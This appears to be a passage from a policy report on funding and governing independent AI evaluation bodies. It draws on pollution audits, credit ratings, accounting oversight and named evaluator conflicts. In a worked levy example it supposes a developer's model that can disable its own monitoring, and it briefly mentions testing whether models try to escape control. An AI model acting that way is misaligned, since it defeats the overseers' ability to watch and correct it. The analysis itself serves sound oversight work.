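Late in the second year, the colleges also took readings at some factories still under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 93 per cent of factories met the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but 59 per cent of the colleges' readings exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the colleges'. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed that a factory complied.

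Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report false compliance. Fifteen audit firms worked under both systems in 2010 and reported more pollution under the new one, so better auditors joining the new system cannot explain the change.

About six months after the last audits, factories under the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The reduction came mostly from water pollution at the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. This is probably because the regulator treated extreme violations much more harshly. It threatened closure or cut off electricity in over 70 per cent of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it was only slightly over. Accurate AI evaluations may likewise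 change developers' behaviour only where somebody acts on the findings.

#### Why the parts cannot be separated

The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together and had too few factories to test each one separately. They also expected the changes to depend on one another. If a central pool pays auditors but factories still choose them, factories can look for a lenient one. Random assignment helps little if the fee is too low to cover the measurements, and without checks auditors can keep a higher fee without doing the measurements.

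The accuracy bonus is a partial exception because it started a year later. Reported pollution under the new system then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations, which suggests that the bonus made auditors more honest. But the researchers did not randomise the timing, so another change at the start of that year could explain the rise. A founder who copies only the central pool therefore cannot cite the Gujarat results as support.

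The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the colleges might eventually have colluded with the auditors. The researchers raised the money for the pool themselves, so they did not test a levy on factories. In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment statewide and required factories to pay a fixed fee, which is closer to a levy. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* explains that software now makes the assignments, so neither auditors nor officials can influence them. J-PAL, a research network to which the four economists belong, does not give figures for the accuracy of audits under the statewide scheme.

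AI evaluation has far fewer companies and more specialised assessors, so assigning assessors at random could send a cybersecurity team to do a biology evaluation. Repeat checks would be easier to adopt. A second team could rerun a random fifth of the tests, provided the developer kept the same version of the model available.

### Bond ratings since 1974

A bond is a loan that investors can buy and sell, and its rating indicates how likely the borrower is to repay. Investors used to pay for ratings, but Moody's began charging the borrowers, known as issuers, in 1970, and Standard and Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. Under this issuer-pays model, a company chooses and pays its own assessor.

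*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. S&P's ratings were lower while only Moody's charged issuers, but the difference disappeared after S&P began charging them too. S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, which reduced the interest rate issuers paid by roughly 0.1 percentage points. The rise occurred only among bonds that probably brought S&P higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a good rating.

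Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, offers a different explanation for the higher ratings, which is that companies may share more private information with an agency they have a contract with. He found that agencies became more accurate and timely at predicting defaults after they started charging issuers, relative to agencies that investors paid. Both studies could be right, because ratings can become more generous and more informative at the same time. Private information alone does not easily explain why S&P's ratings rose only where its conflict of interest was greatest, although those may also be the bonds for which such information matters most.

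An evaluator can get access without being paid by the developer, as METR does. This counters a similar argument developers could make, that they would share more with an evaluator they had hired.

Investors seem to have noticed the bias in issuer-paid ratings. In *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice*, Badoer, Demiroglu and James (2019) found that investors demanded higher interest on a bond when its issuer-paid rating was better than its investor-paid rating. A hospital or regulator reading a developer-funded AI evaluation can make a similar adjustment only if someone else has paid for a second evaluation.

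#### What the 2008 crisis adds

Before the financial crisis, banks bundled home loans into securities and paid agencies to rate them. A bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another, as Kalkar and colleagues describe. Moody's eventually downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006, according to the official US inquiry into the crisis. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of one agency in which the staff who monitored existing ratings were more accurate than the more business-minded team that issued them.

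Besides being paid by issuers, the agencies underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide, an error that a different payer might not have corrected. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that issuers shop for high ratings but argues that ending issuer payment would not by itself make ratings accurate. The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, defends issuer-pays partly because securities with lower ratings did default more often, even during the crisis. That shows the agencies ranked the securities in roughly the right order, but not that so many deserved the top rating.

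AI evaluation today is more like rating mortgage securities in 2006 than rating corporate bonds in 1974, because the product is new, the methods are unsettled and evaluators depend heavily on a few large clients. The bias from having companies pay for their own evaluations could therefore be much larger than a fifth of a rating category.

Reformers have found it hard to take the choice of assessor away from companies. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign credit rating agencies to some new securities, but Congress reduced this to a study and the SEC never created the board. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no market in which the audited company didn't hire its auditor directly. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority is a partial exception, because it can order a financial firm to pay for an outside review and can appoint the reviewer itself, although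 it sometimes lets the firm choose.

### Voluntary pools and trusts

Developers could set up a pooled fund without waiting for a law. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that each leading company contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or an estimated $10 million to $50 million a year. An independent non-profit would run the fund, which would select and pay the assessors. The paper suggests that the Frontier Model Forum provide the first money.

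The formula would be hard to apply fairly. The $10 million to $50 million estimate appears to use companies' total capital spending, which can include much besides AI. A developer that rents its computers might have little capital spending and so pay almost nothing, while a rival that built its own data centres would pay far more. Revenue or total spending on computing would probably be a better measure.

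Companies can leave a voluntary pool, which is its main weakness. The International Accord, which clothing brands fund to make textile factories safer, charges its members on a sliding scale, but brands choose whether to join. An AI fund could require members to commit for five years and pay a penalty for leaving early.

#### The Oversight Board trust

Meta used a trust to protect the Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's content moderation decisions. The trust is irrevocable, so Meta cannot take back money it has paid in. The trust started with $130 million to cover six years. Board members have contracts with the trust's legal entity instead of Meta, and separate trustees must agree before anyone ends a member's contract.

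This arrangement prevents Meta from punishing a decision by immediately cutting off the board's pay. But the board still relies on Meta for further payments, and its position weakens as the money runs down. By the last year of a six-year trust that Meta hasn't renewed, staff may be looking for other jobs. An evaluation body with a similar trust should have the company top it up every year, so that several years of money always remain.

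#### The Health Effects Institute

The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, takes money from both the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry. One committee oversees its research and another reviews the results, and both work independently of the funders and of each other. Industry had questioned two major studies that linked fine particles to early death, and in 2000 the institute published a reanalysis that largely confirmed them.

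The institute's two funders often want different answers, so neither can easily dominate it. If five AI developers funded an evaluation body, they would check one another less effectively, because all of them might prefer lenient evaluations. A government contribution would help, provided the government had no financial stake in the developers.

### Compulsory levies

Companies cannot choose whether to pay a levy. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets an annual budget, which the SEC must approve, and then funds most of it through a levy on public companies and brokers. Under the statute, which PolicyRisk reproduces, each company's share of the levy equals its share of the paying companies' total stock-market value. According to PCAOB's *Accounting Support Fee*, ordinary companies with a market value below $75 million generally pay nothing.

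Under the PCAOB's original proposals, described in FindLaw's *SEC Publishes Proposed PCAOB Rules For Funding*, non-payment would violate securities law, and an auditor could not sign a clean opinion on a company's accounts while the company owed an undisputed fee. An AI law could similarly prevent a developer with overdue fees from receiving a favourable finding, although evaluators should still publish any warning.

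The companies have little control over the PCAOB's budget, but the SEC has a great deal. The board cut its 2026 budget by 9.4 per cent to $362.1 million after pressure from the SEC, and planned to reduce its staff from 864 to 817 (Thomson Reuters, *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move*). The chair's pay fell by 52 per cent. SEC chairman Paul Atkins called oversight of the board "a crucial check" on its authority and compared the fee to a tax (King & Spalding, *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget*, 2026). In November the board approved a further reduction to $350 million for 2027 (Umesh, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*, 2026).

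Companies should not have to fund waste, so somebody needs to approve the budget. But an official who disliked an AI evaluator's findings could use the same power to cut its funding. The law could make this harder by fixing the budget for several years at a time and requiring officials to publish their reasons for any cut.

Drug companies have paid fees towards the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) reviews of new medicines since 1992. They cannot choose another reviewer, and the FDA decides whether to approve each drug. But Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates goals with the industry, including how quickly it will finish reviews. Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs the FDA had approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, although FDA staff disputed the analysis. Companies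 that fund AI evaluations should not negotiate the timetable with the evaluators.

A levy can also fail to cover new kinds of business as an industry changes. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) plans to raise more than $400 million in fees in 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC to Spend About $400 Million to Fund Agency in Fiscal 2026* (2026). The FCC refused to extend the fees to newer online services such as YouTube TV, which compete with the cable companies that do pay. An AI levy that applied only to companies that train large models could similarly miss a company that builds dangerous agents on somebody else's model.

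### Public budgets and donations

Governments can pay for work that no company would choose to fund, such as classified tests or research into better methods, and developers cannot withhold the money. AISI has received about £66 million a year, not counting October's increase. But the amount depends on politics, as CAISI's much smaller budget shows.

Kalkar and colleagues object to making taxpayers pay for evaluation. Companies profit from their products and know the most about the risks, but may spend too little on understanding those risks. Making companies pay for evaluation helps correct this underspending.

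Donations are often the quickest way to start. METR received $17 million in 2024 through the Audacious Project, which pools money from several donors for large projects. AVERI had raised $7.5 million by its launch towards a $13 million target, which would cover 14 staff for two years. The PCAOB spends about 27 times that target in one year.

Koivula and Tlaie consider philanthropy too unpredictable and too small to support the whole field. Donors can also influence a body without asking for anything, because its managers tend to propose projects they expect donors to like. A body can reduce this influence by asking for multi-year grants that are not tied to particular projects, and by limiting how much money it takes from any one donor.

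| Source | Who can stop the money | Main advantage | How it can fail | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fee from the assessed company | That company | Quick to arrange; may encourage the company to share information | Companies look for a lenient assessor | Companies change assessor after a bad finding |
| Voluntary pool | Any contributor | Companies do not choose their own assessor | A large contributor leaves or threatens to | The fund relaxes its rules shortly before renewal |
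| Compulsory levy | The legislature or the agency that approves the budget | Companies cannot opt out | Officials shrink the budget, or newer companies escape the fee | Cuts follow unwelcome findings |
| Government budget | Ministers and legislators | Can pay for classified and unprofitable work | Political priorities change | The body drops subjects that ministers dislike |
| Donations | Donors | Needs no permission from companies or governments | One donor dominates or loses interest | The work programme follows the largest donor's interests |

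### An administrator who assigns and pays evaluators

A levy alone does not stop companies from choosing their evaluators. Listed companies, for example, fund the PCAOB but still pick their own auditors. Kalkar and colleagues would have a fund administrator choose evaluators instead. The administrator would sit within the body that designates evaluators, but its governance would be separate and exclude developers and evaluators. A public authority would approve its budget and fees, and the administrator would publish an independent audit of its accounts every year.

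Suppose a developer has a new model that needs a biology evaluation. The administrator invites qualified evaluators to bid, and each submits a test plan. An independent committee rejects plans that are technically weak or insecure and compares the costs of the rest. If several evaluators are equally suitable, the committee can give them work in turn. The developer can object that an evaluator has a documented conflict of interest or lacks a necessary qualification, but it cannot choose the replacement.

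The administrator pays in stages, for example when the evaluator finishes collecting data and when it delivers its report. The fee does not depend on the result, so evaluators earn nothing extra for finding more failures.

The administrator would divide its money among five accounts:

1. Evaluations.
2. A protected reserve for repeating tests, investigating incidents and retesting models. Neither the funders nor the original evaluator could veto this work.
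3. Grants for better methods, training and new evaluators.
4. Public reports on the overall findings.
5. Administration, including security, appeals and financial audits.

This plan keeps two of Gujarat's four parts, central payment and outside assignment, and replaces the third, routine repeat measurements, with reviews of evaluators' work. It leaves out the fourth, the accuracy bonus, which would be difficult to copy because nobody knows the correct answer for most AI evaluations. The administrator could create some known answers by asking a developer to hide a fault in a model, then check whether the evaluator finds it. Duflo and colleagues cite a similar theoretical proposal.

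If the administrator were the only customer for most evaluators, they would have a reason to tell it what it wanted to hear, and a committee that favoured one view of AI risk could deny work to evaluators with other views. A few evaluators funded separately by donors or governments would help check the administrator's power.

### When the largest payer stops paying

Suppose a body spends $100 million a year and raises it through a levy on five developers. Company A pays 40 per cent, B 30, C 15, D 10 and E 5, all in monthly instalments. In January the body reports that A's newest model can disable its own monitoring. A challenges the levy in court and stops paying, which costs the body about $3.3 million a month.

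With no reserve, the body has to cut its spending by 40 per cent almost at once. It might well drop the evaluation of A's model, because that work is expensive and now in dispute, and A would get what it wanted. A reserve of six months' full spending, or $50 million, would let the body continue unchanged for 15 months, because it only has to replace A's share. A reserve of twelve months' spending would last 30 months.

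| Who stops paying | Lost income per year | No reserve | Six-month reserve ($50 million) | Twelve-month reserve ($100 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $40 million | Immediate cut of 40 per cent | Lasts 15 months | Lasts 30 months |
| A and B | $70 million | Immediate cut of 70 per cent | Lasts about 8.5 months | Lasts about 17 months |
| All five | $100 million | The body closes | Lasts 6 months | Lasts 12 months |

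A lawsuit and an appeal can easily take more than 15 months, so A could hope to outlast the smaller reserve. The larger reserve gives the body a good chance of surviving until a final ruling, unless B also refuses to pay.

The body could instead divide A's share among the others. B's annual bill would then rise from $30 million to $50 million, half the budget, giving B even more power than A had. Capping each payer's share at 25 per cent would reduce A's power from the start, but with only five payers it would raise the bills of C, D and E by two-thirds, so a reserve is fairer to the smaller companies.

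A reserve takes time to build, however. A surcharge of 10 per cent on every bill would raise $50 million in five years and $100 million in ten, before interest. The body would be most vulnerable in its early years, so a government or donor should provide the first reserve. Kalkar and colleagues also want companies to pay in advance, so that the body would learn of any refusal to pay before it had committed the money.

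### Small developers and industry growth

Developers may object that a levy protects large companies from new competitors, and a flat fee could do so. If the five companies in the example each paid $20 million, the charge might barely affect A but could bankrupt E. Charging in proportion to revenue and exempting the smallest companies largely solves this problem. The levy could apply only to revenue above the exemption threshold, so that a company crossing it would not face a sudden bill.

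Kalkar and colleagues would also base fees partly on the work each company creates, including how complex its assessment is. This is fair in one sense, but a small company with a very capable model could face a bill it cannot afford. The fund should cover part of that cost, because a model should still be evaluated when its developer is exempt from the fee.

Another objection is that a levy gives the body a financial interest in the industry's growth. That would be true of the 0.05 per cent contribution that Koivula and Tlaie propose. They see it as an advantage that the fund would grow with AI development, but its income would also halve if investment halved, even if existing models remained just as dangerous. The body's staff would therefore have a reason to hesitate before recommending a slowdown.

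The PCAOB's method avoids most of this by setting the budget first and then dividing the bill. If the revenue of all five companies in the example halved, each would still owe the same amount. The body's staff would gain nothing from faster growth unless the authority approved a larger budget.

Even this method depends on companies being able to pay. If the body found a danger serious enough to justify stopping all sales of advanced AI for two years, its income might disappear along with the developers'. A twelve-month reserve would run out halfway through, so the law should commit the government in advance to funding the body during such a halt.

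## Governing the body and managing conflicts of interest

An evaluation body's board appoints the director, approves the work and sets the rules for staff. A developer or minister who wants less critical findings may therefore try to influence the board, even if the body's funding is secure.

### Appointing and removing the board

In October 2026, Rosenbacke and colleagues published a term sheet, a short outline for discussion, for a body that would judge AI companies rather than evaluate their models. Companies would tell the body who can stop a dangerous system internally, who outside the company checks such decisions, and what happens when AI systems build new ones faster than anyone can check them. The body would publish whether each answer includes a responsible person's name, a date, a number that outsiders can measure, and a power to stop that somebody has used or tested. A company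 that had never used or tested its power to stop could admit this and still pass. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they might gain if companies adopted the idea.

The membership rules would also suit a body that tests models. The board would have five to seven named members, including one each from AI safety research, institutional investment, law or supervision, a sector that uses AI, and a field with long experience of accountability, such as public health. The members would choose the chair. No company or fund being judged could have a seat. Members would serve for three years and be paid from a pooled fund. Only a majority of the other members could remove a member.

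This mix makes it harder for one profession's view of risk to dominate. But the term sheet does not specify who appoints the members, whether they can serve again or what counts as a reason for removal. On a board of five, three members could remove either of the other two because of how they voted. If all the members joined together, every seat would fall vacant at once. A member hoping for another three years would have a reason to please whoever decided on reappointment.

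A single, non-renewable term removes that last incentive, and staggered terms prevent a sudden takeover. But if a government makes every appointment and one seat falls vacant each year, it would appoint four members in four years, which is a majority on a board of seven but not on a board of nine. A board of nine would require nine-year terms, which are long for a field that changes this fast.

Dividing the appointments among several institutions is probably better. On a board of seven with six-year terms, a government, a national science academy and a consumer organisation could each fill some of the seats, and the existing members could fill the rest. None of the four would fill more than two. An outside authority could have a veto over the members' choices. Similarly, a group of financial regulators must approve the trustees of the IFRS Foundation, which oversees international accounting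 standards.

The body's statutes should list the grounds for removing a member, such as incapacity, long absence, a serious leak or a hidden conflict of interest. The member should receive written reasons and be able to appeal to an outside arbitrator. The director needs the same protection, because otherwise a nervous board could give in to a developer and dismiss the director after an unwelcome report.

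Donors sometimes want a board seat too. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, allows its staff to join boards under certain conditions but encourages them to consider becoming observers or giving detailed feedback instead. Observers cannot vote, but they may still influence the board because its members know that the funder decides on the next grant.

### Setting the agenda and signing off reports

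The board should approve a yearly plan and budget but leave methods and conclusions to the staff. Developers and funders can suggest subjects, as OpenAI did when it added a question to METR's investigation, but the body should publish each suggestion and who made it. The body could also reserve a fifth of its staff's time for questions that no funder or developer has raised.

An evaluation agenda can have gaps even when every project on it is sound. OpenAI agreed a separate subject with each of its four embedded organisations. thezvi quotes the company describing the first assessments as complementing its own safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. A subject that OpenAI preferred to avoid could be missing from all four agreements even if every evaluator acted properly. The four organisations could reveal such gaps by publishing a joint list of what none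 of them examined.

Outsiders can also have considerable influence over a report that an evaluation body formally controls, without readers being able to see it. When METR assessed whether Claude Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research, Anthropic had a chance to review and edit the summary, and METR approved the final text, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A reader cannot tell which sentences, if any, Anthropic changed. A body could accept comments instead of edits, keep its draft from before the comments, and publish a list of changes that affected the meaning. Under the term sheet, the company would see the judgement before publication, and the body would print the company's unaltered response beside it.

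The lead evaluator should sign each report after a colleague who did not work on it has checked the evidence. Any team member who disagrees should be able to add a dissent. The board can ask whether staff followed the procedure, but should not change the result. Rosenbacke and colleagues also want supervisors to record their decisions not to act. This would help here because a body can avoid trouble by quietly dropping an investigation.

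### Conflict rules for staff

METR asks its staff to write down the full details of any potential conflict, then consider whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have materially less trust in the assessment. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, quotes this test and doubts that the field as a whole would pass it. The test can catch ties that nobody thought to list, but colleagues of the person concerned apply it, so an evaluation body also needs fixed rules, such as those suggested in the table.

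| Tie | Rule | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | No shares or options in any AI developer; broad investment funds are allowed | Former employees may hold private shares that they cannot sell yet |
| Family | Treat the jobs and shares of partners, dependants, parents and siblings like one's own, where known | Relatives may not want to disclose them |
| Past work | Disclose the last four years; do not evaluate a former employer or client for two | The rule excludes the people who know the company best |
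| Job talks | Report the first serious contact and leave the evaluation that day | Staff may be slow to report it |
| Paid advice | None to any developer, including speaking fees | Unpaid advice can create loyalty too |
| Next job | Wait a year before joining a company one has assessed | Local law may not allow it |
| Secondments | The evaluation body pays and appraises its own staff while they work elsewhere; staff on loan from developers do not see private tests | People on loan expect to return to their employer |

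Staff can also profit from what they know without owning shares. An evaluator who learns that a model has failed a test could bet that its release will be delayed. For this or a similar reason, Coefficient Giving counts prediction-market bets as financial investments. It also bans its staff from trading in companies on a restricted list, but exempts index funds, which is sensible because almost any pension now includes some AI companies.

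#### Gaps in AEF-1

AEF-1, the evaluators' voluntary standard, is weaker than these rules in several places. Its checklist covers whether staff work for the developer or a direct competitor during the evaluation. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) points out that the checklist doesn't cover recent jobs, finished consulting work or pending offers. By comparison, the scientific journal PNAS treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

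Bak-Coleman gives three examples. METR answered "No" to the employment question in an assessment of Anthropic, although one evaluator was discussing a job there. A contributor to METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, had recently left OpenAI, but the report's checklist does not mention this. A researcher who had advised OpenAI on persuasion later co-wrote a Transluce evaluation of one of the company's models.

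The criticism is fair, but it concerns the checklist more than the evaluators' honesty. AEF-1 has a general requirement to disclose relevant conflicts, and Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is METR's own disclosure. But a reader who learns that an evaluator was hoping to work for Anthropic can't tell how much less to trust the report. Recusal would have avoided that uncertainty, because the evaluator would have given up the files, the meetings and any say over the draft.

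AEF-1 also does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling the evaluator. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's embedded organisations, took an investment from Anthropic in 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would let Goodfire continue its work. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Under the American Heart Association and American College of Cardiology's rules for writing medical guidelines, a panel member with ties to a competing manufacturer may join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations concerned.

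Strict conflict-of-interest rules can leave a small team with too few eligible evaluators. Suppose a body has 12 evaluators, of whom four worked at OpenAI in the past two years and two others have partners at Anthropic. If it bars people only from evaluating the company they have ties to, eight can work on OpenAI and ten on Anthropic. If it also bars them from evaluating that company's competitors, only six can work on either. Under the cardiologists' compromise, the other six could explain what they know, but their colleagues would draw the conclusions.

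An evaluation body in California probably could not enforce a one-year waiting period by itself, because the state voids most contracts that stop people from taking another job. A legislature could impose one, as US federal law does for senior bank examiners, who must wait a year before working for a bank they have examined.

### FrontierMath

The best-known hidden conflict of interest in AI evaluation involved a whole organisation, so staff rules would not have prevented it. In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, most of which it kept secret so that models could not learn the answers. That December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 per cent of them, compared with less than 2 per cent for earlier models.

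Epoch did not disclose OpenAI's funding of the benchmark until around the time of that announcement. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role, and might have declined to take part if they had.

Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied in January 2025 that Epoch had made a mistake. Its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch, and he thought it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch was withholding a separate set of problems from OpenAI to check the company's results.

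There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement. Epoch later scored the released version of o3 at about 10 per cent, but both that version and the test conditions differed from December's, so the gap does not show that OpenAI cheated. The damage was that readers had believed the December score came from an independent test.

An evaluation body can avoid this by refusing any contract that hides a funder and by telling contributors who is paying before they start work. It should also get written promises about training, and hold back enough unseen problems to test whether those promises are kept.

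### Accenture at Anthropic

Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture involves a visible conflict of interest, since Anthropic pays Accenture directly. On 18 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Accenture staff would test its models and safeguards from inside the company. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of work.

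Accenture and Anthropic were already business partners. Anthropic (2025) describes the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, which helps companies adopt Claude, and a plan to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. A report that Claude was unsafe could therefore hurt Accenture's sales. By any ordinary reading, Accenture does not meet the AI Evaluator Forum's condition that embedded evaluators have no "other significant commercial business" with the developer.

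Faculty, the Accenture unit that leads the evaluations, is not clearly separate from the rest of the firm. Accenture announced in January that it would buy Faculty, which has more than 400 AI specialists, and make Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, its own chief technology officer (eWeek, *Accenture Expands AI Capabilities With Faculty Acquisition*, 2026). Faculty had already worked on safety with Anthropic and OpenAI.

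Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, it cites the "importance and urgency of this work" as its reason for paying directly. In the long term, it wants the money to come from pooled or government sources. Until then, it plans to use several evaluators with different kinds of funding, and has discussed a pilot with METR in which METR would pay its own costs. It also values Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI.

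These are good reasons to pay somebody. Apollo Research also believes that evaluators should be paid fairly (*Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest*, 2025). But urgency does not justify choosing a firm that also helps to sell the product. Knowledge of business customers partly justifies that choice, and would be most useful for testing how Claude behaves in an office. It is much less relevant to testing whether an unreleased model is trying to escape its developer's control.

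Accenture's size offers some protection. Even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture, at $200 million a year it would be about 0.3 per cent of the firm's revenue of roughly $70 billion, far below the limits on dependence that other professions set. But $200 million could be a large share of Faculty's income, and the managers who decide what goes into a report may care more about their unit's results than the firm's. The joint business adds to the pressure. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $25 million from its audit in 2000 and $27 million from other work for Enron, so a dispute over the accounts could have cost it both.

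ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the arrangement is not exclusive and that Accenture plans to do similar work for other developers. More clients would make Faculty less dependent on Anthropic, but would also give it access to several competitors' secrets and a reason to please the whole industry.

Accenture could reduce the conflict by giving Faculty separate managers, excluding Claude sales from their bonuses and having an outside panel approve the reports. A simpler solution is to use Accenture for tests that someone else can repeat, and ask an evaluator with no business ties to judge whether the model is safe enough.

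### Evaluators who work inside the company

People who spend every day in a company can come to see its problems as its managers do, even if somebody else pays them. In an extreme example from aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long relied on manufacturers' own employees to check aircraft on its behalf. The FAA used to appoint these employees, and they reported to its engineers. From 2009, Boeing selected them and they reported to Boeing managers.

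Boeing's employees checked much of the 737 MAX this way, including most of the detailed plans for showing that it met the rules. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down, killing 346 people. A congressional inquiry found that a Boeing pilot in a simulator test had taken more than ten seconds to respond to the software, with potentially catastrophic results, and that some of the employees acting for the FAA knew about the test but did not tell the agency. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 per cent of Boeing staff in this role reported feeling undue pressure.

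In 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve each of these employees, allowed them to contact the agency directly, and barred the company from interfering with their work. An expert panel reported in 2024 that Boeing had improved its arrangements but could still retaliate against them through pay and layoff decisions.

Embedded AI evaluators are in a better position because they keep their own employer. They are more like bank supervisors, who often had desks inside the banks they examined. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. He found that the supervisors deferred to the banks, and one official reported seeing the capture set in within three weeks.

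#### What rotation can and cannot do

The usual way to keep inspectors from forming friendships with the staff they inspect is to rotate them regularly. American nuclear inspectors, whom Bak-Coleman identifies as a model for embedded evaluators, work full-time at a power plant but normally stay no more than seven years. A new inspector may also question something the last one had learned to ignore, and inspectors who know a successor will read their files have a reason to be careful.

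Rotation does not change who pays the evaluator or who can end the contract. Gujarat's original audit scheme required rotation, and the false readings continued. If capture can begin in three weeks, a limit of several years will not prevent it. Newcomers also know less, so they have to rely more on the company's explanations. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI lasts only four months, and its six staff may leave just as they start to understand the systems.

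A body could keep embedded staff in place for about 18 months and replace them a few at a time, so that someone always knows the systems. The people inside should collect the evidence, and colleagues who have never worked there should draw the conclusions.

### Shared beliefs and social ties

According to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, poorly designed outside assessment could miss the most consequential sources of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. Evaluators who learned about AI risk from the same colleagues as the developers did could easily make the first two mistakes. If both groups believe, for instance, that a careful company has to build dangerous models before a careless one does, neither is likely to question whether the company should build them.

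Bak-Coleman traces such ties among the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum. Many of these members grew with money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much of the research on catastrophic AI risk. Wealthy investors in AI companies also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. The head of Guidelight, one of the members, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics and then worked for a philanthropic fund. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel about a similar network around BP and Shell.

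Political opponents of AI regulation have made a related complaint. The Straits Times reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and others have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. That addresses concerns about funding, but not about friendships or a shared outlook. A developer that replaces a paid consultancy with an unpaid non-profit may therefore exchange a financial conflict of interest for a personal or ideological one.

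Bak-Coleman's map shows that the connections exist, but not that they have softened any finding, and METR's report on OpenAI's agents was unflattering. A shared fear of catastrophe could also make evaluators too severe. Bak-Coleman replies that evaluators must appear independent as well as be independent, because the public has to trust them. He is right that good intentions cannot resolve that concern.

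The main defence of these ties is that the expertise is scarce, and Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that rules can reduce the dependence and make it easier to see, but not remove it. Scarcity is a convincing reason to accept such ties in someone who has to inspect a training run, but a poor reason to fill the board from the same circle, because statisticians, accident investigators, lawyers and doctors can all judge whether the evidence supports a conclusion.

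An evaluation body can also seek out disagreement. Before a test, it could ask two people with opposing views of the risk to write down which results would change their minds, and publish both answers with the findings. It could pay for an occasional second evaluation by a team that does not depend on developers' goodwill. Redwood Research may be such a team. According to a comment on the LessWrong post *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, Redwood relies little on official relationships with developers, so losing them would be unfortunate but would not threaten its existence.

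### Pressure from governments

A government may want a gentler report on a company it regards as a national champion, or a harsher one on a company it is in a dispute with. It can apply pressure through appointments, as the removal of CAISI's new head after four days showed. The remaining staff will notice which reports caused trouble.

In August 2025 President Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, hours after the bureau published weak employment figures. The bureau announces its publication dates long in advance, so the figures were already out by then. An evaluation body can likewise announce when each report will appear, so that any delay is visible and somebody has to explain it.

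The body should also publish any instruction it receives from a minister. Some instructions will involve secrets, but Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a useful rule for decision records: officials may classify a record's content but never its existence. Readers would then at least know that the government had intervened. If developers permit it, the body can also make intervention less effective by agreeing with an institute in another country to repeat some of each other's tests.

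A determined government could still replace a public body's leadership or threaten a private one's licence.

### Warning signs

Outsiders can rarely watch a body make decisions, but they can compare what it publishes from year to year. Most of the signs below could have innocent explanations, so several together, or one that keeps getting worse, should cause more concern than a single instance.

| Sign | Where to look | Possible innocent explanation |
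|---|---|---|
| Board members or directors leave early without published reasons | Board lists and annual reports | Illness or family matters |
| The register of recusals stays empty | The body's conflict disclosures | A very small team with no industry background |
| Several evaluators join a company soon after assessing it | Staff pages and professional profiles | Few other employers need their skills |
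| The plan drops a subject after a dispute with a developer or minister | Successive yearly plans | Another body has taken over the subject |
| Reports contain no dissents and no findings that embarrass the company | Several years of reports | The company really has improved |
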